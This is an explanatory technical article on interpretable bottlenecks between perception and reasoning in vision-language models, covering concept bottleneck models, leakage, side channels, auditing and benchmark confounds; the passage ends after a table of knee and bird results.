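# Interpretable Bottlenecks Between Perception and Reasoning in Multimodal Models, and Their Effect on Auditing and Accuracy

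## What an interpretable bottleneck is and how its effects are measured

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Most such models connect an image network to a language network through a small trained layer. This layer passes on vectors, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meanings, so a person who inspects them learns almost nothing about what the image network has found. An interpretable bottleneck puts something people can read between the two networks, such as a list of named concepts or a written description, and visual information has to pass through it before the reasoning starts.

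Interpretable bottlenecks are attractive for auditing, which means using the intermediate representation to predict, explain, catch or correct what the model does. They may reduce accuracy, because a description that people can follow may leave out information that the unlabeled vectors carry, but they may also improve it if the named concepts are a better guide to the answer than incidental features of the training images. Determining the effect requires careful definitions, because several quite different arrangements are called bottlenecks.

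### From photograph to answer

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen. A red apple lies on a white table, and a green apple lies on a wooden counter behind it. The question is "What color is the apple on the white table?", which Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, used as an example when they introduced a large collection of questions about photographs. (The photograph is made up; the question is theirs.)

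The first component, the vision encoder, cuts the photograph into square patches and computes a vector for each. In the models that Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) trained for *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The red apple might cover a dozen of them. The second component, the connector, maps each patch vector into the space in which the language model represents words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used the simplest possible connector for their model LLaVA, a single matrix W:

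H = W · Z

Here Z holds the encoder's vectors and H holds the results, called visual tokens, each the same length as a word vector. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's word vectors as one sequence and generates the answer one piece at a time. *LRCP* (2026) describes this chain of encoder, connector and language model as the architecture of most current large vision-language models.

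H is the link that people can't read. A word vector belongs to a vocabulary entry that anyone can look up. A visual token has the same length as a word vector, but training doesn't require it to lie near one. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone on 595,000 captioned images, then trained W and the language model together. In both stages, the loss depended only on the probability of the correct text, so it didn't favor a W that produced readable tokens over one that predicted the text equally well without them. Here, "end-to-end" means that the link is learned for the task, with no requirement that people can read it.

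Newer models often have more than one such link. In the Qwen3-VL models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), a two-layer network merges each square of four neighboring patch vectors into one visual token. The models also add features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes designs with cross-attention, in which layers of the language model draw on the visual vectors repeatedly instead of receiving them once at the start. Making all visual information in such a model pass through a readable step requires replacing or removing every one of these links.

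### Four readable links

#### Named concept scores

The oldest of the four is a list of concepts, fixed in advance, with a score for each. For the kitchen, the scores might be apple 0.99, table 0.97, white 0.95, red 0.90 and green 0.88. The part of the system that answers receives only these five numbers. They are easy to read, but a short list can lose information, and here nothing links red to the apple on the table. Someone would have to add a concept for that or score each object separately. Most work with concept scores has dealt with classification, where the model gives one label to the whole image and this problem is less serious.

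Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this design its usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their tasks was to grade the severity of arthritis from a knee x-ray, by way of ten clinical variables such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. A concept bottleneck model is a composition of two functions,

y = f(g(x))

where g maps the image x to k concept values and f maps those k values to the answer y. The prediction depends on the image only through g(x). The training data consist of triples: an image, its true concepts c and its true answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of learning f and g from them.

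- Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts from images, and separately fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f on the concepts that g predicts, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss.

With independent training, f learns from perfect concepts but receives imperfect ones in use, a mismatch that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) counts as the main weakness of the scheme. Sequential training removes the mismatch. Joint training lets the answer loss adjust g, so the concept scores can drift toward whatever helps the answer and may come to carry information that their names do not cover, which is called leakage. The constant λ controls how far the scores can drift. As λ approaches zero,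 the concepts drop out, leaving an ordinary end-to-end model. As λ grows without limit, the scheme approaches sequential training.

A person can intervene by overwriting a concept value, and f then computes a new answer. If a radiologist judges that the supposed bone spur is an artifact of the x-ray, she can set that value to "absent" and see whether the predicted grade changes. Koh and colleagues stress that such a change is in the model's estimate and does not show what would happen if a surgeon removed a real spur.

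Having experts label the true concepts is expensive. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes the common substitute, which is to use an existing vision-language model for the labeling. One version uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions, and takes the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "red apple" as the concept's value. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the names at the bottleneck are then only as trustworthy as CLIP's matching.

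#### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order. It finds the features first, and people or language models name them afterwards. It takes an activation vector x from inside a network and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, typically 10 to 100 times as large as the vector is long. Kravets and colleagues give the standard definition. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present,

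E(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from those strengths,

x̂ = W_dec E(x) + b_dec

and training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖E(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. This λ is different from the one in joint training. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used the same two-part loss on the activations of language models, before the method spread to images.

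In the kitchen image, a visual token from the middle of the red apple might have two strong features, labeled "apples and other fruit" and "the color red". Each patch has its own token, so the position of the features can show which apple is red if the encoder keeps local information in its place. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions, and that a low training loss does not by itself imply interpretability.

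Kravets and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that others had already trained on a language model's text activations, and whose features already had labels. They added the autoencoders' error in reconstructing the visual tokens to the connector's training loss. This trains the connector to produce visual tokens that the text features can describe.

#### A text description

The third link is ordinary text. A captioning model describes the photograph as "a red apple on a white table, with a green apple on the counter behind", and a language model that never receives the image answers from that description. Liu and colleagues used this link to make training data for LLaVA. They gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of a photograph and the coordinates of labeled boxes around its objects, and it wrote questions and answers as though it could see the photograph, producing about 158,000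 samples in all. Anybody can read a caption, and the language model needs no new training to use one. But if the caption is only "a kitchen with two apples", the language model can't recover their colors. How well this works therefore depends heavily on whether the captioning model receives the question before it writes.

#### A scene graph and a program

A scene graph records the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. Hudson and Manning started from graphs that people had drawn up for photographs and attached a small program to every question. The program for the apple question has four steps. On the kitchen photograph it would run as follows:

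1. Select the tables. There is one.
2. Keep those that are white. The table stays.
3. Follow the relation "on" from the table to an apple. This reaches the first apple; the second is on the counter.
4. Look up that apple's color. The answer is red.

One can inspect every intermediate result and trace a wrong answer to a missing relation, a wrong color or a program that misstates the question. In use, a model has to build the graph. The system in *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (2021) runs an object detector and describes each object by 1,313 class scores and 622 attribute scores, so each "symbol" is a row of 1,935 numbers. A second component translates the question into a program, and it can also fail. Vision-language models that select among detected objects share part of this approach. In their survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Pantazopoulos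 and Özyiğit (2025) write that those models reason about objects interpretably but are limited to fixed categories and handle fine spatial relations poorly. They also report that patch-based models have largely replaced these object-based ones.

### Hard and soft bottlenecks

In a hard bottleneck, the reasoning component receives only the readable representation. The form f(g(x)) is hard by construction. A caption is also a hard bottleneck when a language model receives it without the image, as is a scene graph when it is a program's only input.

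The bottleneck in Kravets and colleagues' model is soft. Training pulls the visual tokens toward vectors that the text features can reconstruct, but the language model still receives the tokens themselves, including the unlabeled part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Passing on only the reconstruction x̂ would make the bottleneck hard, and the loss in accuracy would then depend on what the discarded part contained.

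Two other designs resemble bottlenecks but behave differently. A multitask model predicts concepts and the answer from the same internal layers. Changing a predicted concept does not change the answer, because the model does not compute the answer from the concepts. A model with a side channel does use the concepts, but a second path carries uninterpreted information around them. Koh and colleagues observe that one can no longer cleanly intervene on a single concept in such a model, since the second path may convey that concept too.

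Hardness depends on which routes exist. It doesn't tightly limit how much information a route carries, and a concept score with many decimal places can carry more than a yes or a no. Terminology also varies. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses "Soft CBM" for a model whose concept layer passes on graded values instead of yes-or-no decisions. Such a model can still be a hard bottleneck as defined here.

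### What an auditor does with the readable step

Claims that a model is "easier to audit" conflate at least four activities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

An auditor can read the step to learn what the model has detected in the kitchen, but only if the names are right. For concept scores, the auditor can check the names against true labels, though plain accuracy overstates performance on rare concepts. If one image in a hundred contains a lemon, a model that never detects lemons is 99 percent accurate. Debole and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how well the scores rank images that have the concept above images that lack it. For sparse features, Kravets and colleagues use a matching rate. A second model receives the image and the labels of the three strongest features at a given layer, and the layer counts as a match if at least one label describes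 something visible. This test is lenient because the other two labels may be wrong.

Predicting the answer from the step is harder. The auditor sees "red 0.90, green 0.88" and has to say what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If f is a linear layer, the auditor can multiply each concept value by its weight and add the results. If a large language model replaces f, the auditor has to guess how it will use a caption. Prediction works only to the extent that the step is faithful, meaning that it is what causes the answer.

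To catch an error, an auditor must notice that something is wrong and reject the answer. This ability needs its own measure because a decent model is right most of the time, so an auditor who accepts every answer will look competent. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) gave each participant eight items that the model had classified correctly and two that it had misclassified, and analyzed the two kinds separately.

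The last use is correction, where the auditor changes "on the counter" to "on the table", or overwrites a concept value, and the answer should improve. Koh and colleagues simulated this with an oracle that always supplies the true value, which shows what a perfect expert could achieve. Bogani and colleagues tested it with people. Some participants saw only the model's label, others also saw its concepts, and a third group could also edit the concepts. Comparing the groups separates the benefit of seeing the concepts from the benefit of editing them.

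### Benchmarks and fair comparisons

Five benchmarks recur in research on these questions.

- CUB is a set of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Koh and colleagues use 112 yes-or-no attributes from it, such as wing color and beak shape, as concepts.
- CLEVR, which Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built as a diagnostic test, poses questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Each scene comes with an exact scene graph and each question with a program, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes.
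- GQA applies the same idea to 113,000 real photographs, with 22 million questions and a balanced selection of 1.7 million.
- POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), asks whether a given object is in the image, yes or no. In its hardest split, "adversarial", the absent objects are ones that often accompany what is present, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.
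- MME is a broader test that yields one score for perception and one for cognition, with a joint maximum of 2,800. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) uses a part of it that covers the existence, number, position and color of objects.

A difference in accuracy can be attributed to the bottleneck only if the compared models have the same vision encoder, language model, training data, compute and tuning effort. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) uses this kind of control for a related question, swapping one vision encoder for another and keeping the rest of the pipeline identical. Few comparisons of readable and unreadable links between perception and reasoning are as well controlled.

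Training data are the easiest thing to get wrong when measuring a bottleneck's effect. A concept bottleneck model trained on CUB has 112 labels per photograph that an ordinary classifier never receives, so a good result may be due partly to the labels and not at all to the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues ran three controls that help separate the two effects. Their standard model keeps the narrow layer but is trained without the concept labels. A second control also removes the narrow layer. The third is a multitask model, which learns from the concept labels but doesn't have to pass its answer through the concepts. It is the right comparison for measuring how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy.

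Tests of correction on CUB can also overstate how much correction helps. Because the original attribute labels are noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so that all crows have black wings. The "true" concepts are then determined by the species, and an oracle that supplies them gives the model information derived from the answer. The researchers restricted corrections to parts of the bird visible in the photograph but still called the results optimistic.

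Differences in tuning are harder for readers to detect. Kravets and colleagues trained their models with and without the added loss using the same frozen networks and data, so the comparison is mostly well controlled. However, they chose how many layers to constrain by looking at scores on GQA, POPE, MME and one other benchmark, then compared the models on the same four benchmarks. This could favor the constrained model, since the unconstrained model had no corresponding setting to adjust. They based the choice on a single pairing of encoder and language model, so the comparison for the other pairings is less affected.

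Scene graphs can come from human curation or from a detector, and only results on detector-produced graphs measure a complete system. *Graphhopper* (2021) reports both kinds of result, but its detector results use a pruned version of GQA, which makes them hard to compare with other papers' scores. *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* by default supplies the correct program for each question, in order to study execution apart from parsing errors. This is a sensible way to study a component, but an end-to-end model gets no such help. Compute can also be unequal, because a caption pipeline runs a captioner as well as the model that answers, and may gain from the extra computation alone.

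A score also needs a floor. Hudson and Manning found that a model given only the text of GQA questions, with no image at all, answered 42.1 percent correctly, against 89.3 percent for people. A bottleneck that let through no visual information whatever could thus still score above 40, and a loss of five points is a larger share of what vision contributes than it appears to be. On POPE, where half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says yes gets an F1 score of 0.667. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds.)

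The rule used to score a one-word answer can change a benchmark result by more than the bottleneck does. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) ran a version of LLaVA on POPE and scored its output with two rules. The first compared the model's internal scores for the lower-case tokens "yes" and "no", which the model never produces at that point; it produces "Yes" or "No" with a leading space. This rule gave an F1 of 76.1 on the adversarial split. The second rule included the forms the model does produce and gave 82.2 for the same model, images and generated answers. None of the six papers they surveyed stated which rule it had used, and the baselines those papers reported for this model and split ranged from 73.5 to 82.1. Jayakumar and Thilak could not tell how much of that spread came from scoring, since numerical precision and prompt wording may also have differed.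 A difference of two or three points between a model with an interpretable bottleneck and a baseline copied from another publication is therefore not evidence either way until someone has run both through the same script.

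## Theory: what a bottleneck can cost, when it can help, and how information leaks around it

Passing an image through a list of concepts can lose information about the image but can't add any. The data processing inequality states this exactly. Write X for the image, C for the concepts that a model computes from it, and Y for the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; C), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The difference between the two sides is I(Y; X | C), which is what the image still reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the concepts.

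A hard bottleneck also cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. Any predictor that works from the concepts, f(g(x)), is itself a function of the image x, so the best predictor on images is at least as accurate as the best predictor on concepts.

However, the bottleneck loses no information about Y if I(Y; X | C) = 0. The concepts are then sufficient, a condition that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez call the Markovian assumption in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). Whether it holds depends on the question. For example, the description "a red apple on a white table" is enough to answer a question about the apple's color, but not one about the number of table legs.

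The inequality applies only to concepts computed from the image, so a model can exceed its limit when a person corrects a concept. That person may know something the image doesn't show. Havasi and colleagues noticed this in the CUB bird dataset, where knowing the belly color can settle the species even when the photograph hides the belly.

### An object in one of eight positions

Suppose an object sits at one of eight equally likely positions in a row, and the vocabulary has only two words, "left" for positions 1 to 4 and "right" for 5 to 8. A model that receives only this word can answer "left or right?" with 100 percent accuracy. For "which position?", it has to choose among four candidates, so its accuracy is at most 25 percent, compared with 12.5 percent without the image. The word conveys one of the three bits needed to identify the position.

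If the model passes on a score for "left" instead of a word, it might give 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 for positions 1 to 4, and 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 for positions 5 to 8. An auditor who reads anything above 0.5 as "left" will find the concept correct every time. But the second decimal place separates the positions within each half, so f can recover the exact position, and accuracy on "which position?" returns to 100 percent. If f can distinguish m different scores, the accuracy ceiling is m/8. Rounding these scores to one decimal place leaves four distinct values and a ceiling of 50 percent.

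The auditor can no longer tell from the label what f used. She takes 0.94 for a fairly confident "left", when it actually encodes position 2. If she then confirms that the object is on the left by setting the score to 1, f will probably treat this as 0.98, the nearest value it was trained on, and answer "position 4". Accuracy for objects on the left falls from 100 percent to 25 percent, although the concept was right both before and after she changed the score.

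Joint training favors such a code. With the usual cross-entropy losses, scores of exactly 1 and 0 have no concept loss but leave an answer loss of ln 4, about 1.39. The scores above have an average concept loss of about 0.05 and let the answer loss approach zero. The code therefore gives a lower total loss for any λ below about 27, and packing the scores closer to 1 and 0 would raise this limit. In principle, no finite λ rules out leakage, but in practice training may fail to find a code that fine, or f may be unable to read it.

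### Why a trained model can still gain

The inequality compares the best possible predictors, but a trained model falls short of them because its data are limited and its training is imperfect. A bottleneck can reduce this shortfall, sometimes by more than it reduces the best possible performance.

A bottleneck most clearly helps when training data are limited. Suppose a learner faces the easy question, "left or right?", and memorizes the answer for each position it has seen and guesses for the rest. After eight random examples, it has a 34 percent chance of not having seen a given position, so its expected accuracy is about 83 percent. A learner that receives the word "left" or "right" instead of the position has only two cases to memorize, so its expected accuracy after eight examples is about 99.8 percent. Real networks generalize between neighboring positions, which would narrow the gap.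 Part of the gain also comes from the labels or pretraining that taught the first component to produce the word.

A short concept list also acts as regularization, meaning it restricts the model so that it fits less of the noise in its training data. A linear layer from 112 concepts to 200 bird species has 22,400 weights, while one from a 2,048-number image vector to the same species has 409,600 and therefore many more ways to fit that noise.

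Some of those accidents are spurious cues. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) cites a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves, because only the wolves stood in snow in its training photographs. If the concepts describe ears and muzzles but not snow, f has no direct access to the snow. Accuracy may then fall on photographs like those in the training set but rise on photographs of huskies in snow.

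This protection is incomplete because g can still use the snow to decide what the ears look like. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score, for concept bottleneck models trained on CUB. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened even in a model whose two parts were trained independently. The researchers caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept layers, so the maps are grounds for suspicion but not for a firm conclusion.

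A text bottleneck can also improve accuracy by allowing the use of a stronger reasoner. A language model trained on a lot of text about birds can apply that knowledge to a caption but not to a row of unlabeled numbers. The inequality applies when the comparison is with an equally capable reasoner that works from the image vectors, and nobody may have trained one. If the only alternative is a weak predictor, the language model may be more accurate even though the caption discards spatial detail.

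### Why random concepts can work as well as real ones

Many concept bottlenecks compute their scores from an image vector, or embedding, that a network such as CLIP has already produced. Let z be an embedding of d numbers. Each concept has a direction, such as CLIP's vector for the phrase "red apple", and its score is the dot product of that direction with z. Stack k directions as the rows of a matrix A and the scores are

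s = A z

If A contains at least d independent directions, this map can be inverted:

z = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ s

For instance, in two dimensions with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), an embedding of (3, 1) gives scores of 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, which recovers the embedding. For any linear classifier on the embedding with weights W, a linear classifier on the scores with weights W(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ gives the same answer for every image.

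This argument holds regardless of what the directions mean. Randomly drawn directions are linearly independent with probability one, so d random "concepts" are enough to match the linear classifier exactly. A common version of CLIP has 512-number embeddings, so any 512 phrases with linearly independent vectors would be enough, whatever their subject.

The inversion requires precise scores and a predictor with unrestricted weights. If the directions are nearly parallel, the required weights become very large and small errors in the scores overwhelm the result. Thresholding the scores to yes or no prevents exact inversion. Limiting the number of concepts also prevents it, which is why some evaluations impose a limit.

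Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found much the same thing experimentally. The task was to tell whether a handwritten 0, 1, 6 or 7 was even. Each concept was a random plane through the space of pixel values, and was "true" for images on one side of the plane. One network learned to predict these meaningless labels, and a second predicted whether the digit was even from the first network's scores. Accuracy was 59.16 percent with one random concept and 92.39 percent with 100, compared with 99 percent for a network working directly from the pixels.

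The inversion argument doesn't strictly cover this result, because there were far fewer scores (100) than pixels (784) and the networks weren't linear. But images of digits vary along far fewer than 784 independent directions, so 100 scores can capture most of what distinguishes them. Even the yes-or-no labels of the 100 planes alone gave 78.27 percent.

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the names at a bottleneck describe what the scores measure. Replacing every name with a random word would change neither the scores nor the accuracy. A useful control is to train the same predictor on the same number of random directions in the embedding. If it does as well, the accuracy came from the embedding, and any argument for the names needs other evidence.

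### How researchers define and measure leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by removing concepts. On the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, they trained models with only one of the ten clinical variables at a time and compared each with an "oracle" that predicts the arthritis grade from that variable's true value. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across variables. The jointly trained single-variable models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 that a joint model achieved with all ten. A predicted value labeled "bone spurs" must therefore carry more information about the grade than the true bone-spur value does.

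They concluded that joint training caused the leakage, since independent and sequential training don't reward the first network for encoding the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can occur without that reward. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", both of which were now false for every image. They then froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using the first network's two scores. The true concepts carry no information here, so accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent.

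This happens because a score reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not a 4". A 9, for example, may look more like a 4 than a 0 does. The scores therefore preserve some of the layout of the original images, which the second network can use.

Leakage gets worse when concepts are missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent coordinates were positive, but the model had labeled concepts for only two of them. If those two agree, they determine the answer. If they disagree, the third decides and the model can only guess, so the two concepts alone allow at most 75 percent accuracy. The paper mistakenly gives this limit as about 83 percent, though its own network trained on the true concepts reached 75. A jointly trained bottleneck with two scores exceeded 90 percent. Adding an unlabeled third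 score for the missing coordinate didn't stop the leakage, because that score didn't consistently represent the coordinate. Removing correlations between concepts didn't help in a related test either, since uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

These results suggest a simple measure of leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor on the true concepts. For the eight positions, it is 100 − 25 = 75 points. But the measure can't detect leakage when the true concepts fully determine the label, because the best possible predictor is then 100 percent accurate. Havasi and colleagues jointly trained a concept bottleneck model on CUB, whose cleaned-up concepts fully determine the species, with a small λ of 0.01. It predicted all 112 concepts correctly on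 only 0.1 percent of images but still named the species correctly on 82.1 percent. Because that accuracy is below 100 percent, the measure would show no leakage.

Information-theoretic definitions avoid that problem. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two that researchers now use. Write Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of concept i and Cᵢ for its true value. Task leakage means that the representation reveals more about the answer than the true concept does:

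I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Inter-concept leakage means that it reveals more about some other concept j than the true value does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the eight-position example, the score carries three bits about the position and the true concept carries one, so there are two bits of task leakage. However, definitions of leakage differ. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts only information outside the whole concept set. Under this definition, a "wing color" score that also reveals the beak's shape does not leak if beak shape is in the set, but it would mislead an auditor who reads the scores one by one.

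Mutual information is easy to compute for eight positions but hard to estimate for real networks, whose representations are continuous and often have many dimensions. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an estimator mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The estimator followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used inside it.

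*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes two cruder tests that may be more practical. The first shuffles the concepts, so any remaining accuracy above chance must come from something other than their meaning. The second replaces the model's own concept values with the true ones and checks whether accuracy falls, as it did when the auditor set "left" to 1. Label-free CBM, a widely used design that takes its concept values from CLIP, showed strong leakage on these tests.

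The standard remedy is to use hard concepts. If f is trained on true yes-or-no labels and receives only yes-or-no predictions, it can't use extra information in the second decimal place. Havasi and colleagues found that a hard model on CUB got every concept right for 68.0 percent of images and the species right for 79.5 percent, about three points below the best leaky model's species accuracy. Since the concepts were sufficient, this loss was avoidable in theory. The researchers traced it to a network that predicted each concept separately and so could give a bird two incompatible attributes. When they let each prediction depend on the earlier ones, species accuracy rose to 81.7 percent and the share of images with every concept right rose to 81.4 percent.

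### Side channels

When the concepts are not sufficient, predicting them more accurately can't close the accuracy gap with an end-to-end model. A side channel restores the missing information openly by changing the predictor to f(c, z), where z is a set of extra values that a network computes from the image without labels. If z can carry enough information, the highest achievable accuracy returns to that of an end-to-end model, but the concepts then explain only part of the answer.

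How large a part they could explain is what Havasi and colleagues measure with a completeness score, the information that the concepts carry about the answer divided by the information in the concepts and image together:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

The score is one third for "which position?" and one for "left or right?". A high score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concepts, because with a side channel, f could take the whole answer from z without using the concept list, even if the list is sufficient.

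Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, directly measure how much a model uses its side channel. They run each model in two modes. In the default mode, f receives the concepts and the side channel. In "bottleneck mode", they replace the side channel's values with a distribution that doesn't depend on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images on which the two modes give the same answer. Suppose that in the eight-position example the concept is "left" and the side channel specifies which of the four positions on the left. Without the side channel, the model has to guess among four positions, so the score would be 25 percent.

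Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the digits were the concepts and a sufficiently flexible f needed nothing else. Debot and Marra added a penalty to the training loss for disagreement between the modes. For predicting whether a face in a photograph is young, a linear model reached 84.75 percent accuracy with the penalty and 84.94 percent without it. With the penalty, the largest weights moved from unnamed side-channel values to concepts such as gray hair. The loss of accuracy isn't always this small. A linear f can't compute "exactly one of these two concepts is true", so it will use a side channel for that even if the concepts are sufficient. On the addition task, models with such simple predictors were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, so choosing a readable f can make a model rely on information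 that is harder to read.

The score can be misleadingly high. If 90 percent of the correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" in bottleneck mode and is perfect in default mode scores 90 percent, although every "yes" came through the side channel. The score also assumes that the concepts themselves don't leak. The coded scores for "left" involve no side channel, so they would score 100 percent. Sampling error is also larger than Debot and Marra suggest. For a score of 60 percent on 1,000 images, they give a 95 percent interval of 58 to 62, but the bound they cite gives roughly 56 to 64.

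### Whether leakage is acceptable

Most of this research treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, the argument goes, so a model that admits no other information will be too inaccurate for anyone to use. Leakage should be controlled and not eliminated, and it is "benign" if it meets two conditions:

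- *Sufficiency*: the extra values carry everything about the answer that the concepts lack.
- *Localization*: what the model knows about a concept sits in the part of the representation that a person overwrites when correcting it.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The term is the answer loss when all the concepts are set to their true values, so it trains f to give good answers from corrected concepts.

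The main experiment used CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with those concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabeled values, trained with the added term, reached 73.31 percent accuracy. An independently trained bottleneck without a side channel reached 47.61 percent. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the side-channel model also responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the bottleneck without a side channel. When the side-channel model was trained without the added term, the overlap was 2.01.

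This is good evidence that leakage needn't make a model unresponsive to corrections, but weaker evidence that the leaky model reasons like the non-leaky one. The two models can agree on five large weights while 500 small ones together determine the answer. The difference in accuracy also means that the leaky model was right and the other wrong on at least a quarter of the images, and the 22 concepts are least likely to explain those cases.

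Espinosa Zarlenga replies to this kind of objection that, with an incomplete list, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. But that isn't true of a hard bottleneck. Its concepts may not determine the correct species, but they do determine the model's answer, right or wrong, so an auditor who knows f can work out that answer. Someone who needs to predict the model's behavior may accept lower accuracy in exchange, though 26 points is a large loss. The position paper also sets aside the concern that leaked information may carry spurious cues or make corrections unreliable on unfamiliar images. It accepts the concern as legitimate but regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

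Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, published a more technical reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when the first condition, localization, holds exactly and the second, sufficiency, holds arbitrarily closely.

The trouble is that f learns to read the side channel together with the model's predicted concepts, including the wrong ones. Suppose that the side channel counts places from the start of whichever half the model has predicted. For an object at position 5, the model wrongly predicts "left" and the side channel says 5, so f correctly answers 5. A person now changes "left" to "right". The side channel still says 5, f counts five places from the start of the right half, and the result is position 9, which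 doesn't exist. (The example is simpler than the one in the proof, but the correction does its damage in the same way.)

People are also unlikely to correct every concept, which is the only case that Espinosa Zarlenga's added term covers. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts and followed 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss slightly, but in 91.2 percent of the orders the loss was higher at some stage than with no corrections. A second term, which penalizes any single correction that increases the loss, reduced that share to 51.4 percent while accuracy stayed at about 78 percent.

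The 91.2 percent counts any increase, and most were small. The largest increase during correction averaged 0.0054, compared with a harm of 0.0198 from full correction in models trained without either term. The corrections were also always true and came in random order. An expert would choose which concepts to check and would sometimes get them wrong, and neither paper tested this.

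## Benchmark comparisons of concept bottlenecks with unrestricted image classifiers

Image classification is the easiest setting for measuring how much a concept bottleneck reduces accuracy, because models with and without one can choose from the same list of labels. Systems from around 2009 recognized faces and animals through named attributes, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches again in 2020, using modern networks for both.

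### Knees and birds

For each task, Koh and colleagues took an established image network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained versions of the resulting model independently, sequentially and jointly. The knee data contained 36,369 x-rays that radiologists had graded on a four-level scale. The models predicted the grade as a number, so the error below is the root mean squared error in grades. For the birds, the error is the share of test photographs whose species the model got wrong.

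| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard (narrow layer, no concept labels) | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee X-rays, the joint bottleneck's error was 0.023 lower than the standard model's. The multitask model, which used the same concept labels without a bottleneck, reduced the error by 0.016. The labels therefore helped, but the remaining 0.007 is within the variation between training runs, so the bottleneck made no measurable difference. This task favors concept bottlenecks, because radiologists use the ten labeled variables when they assign the grade.

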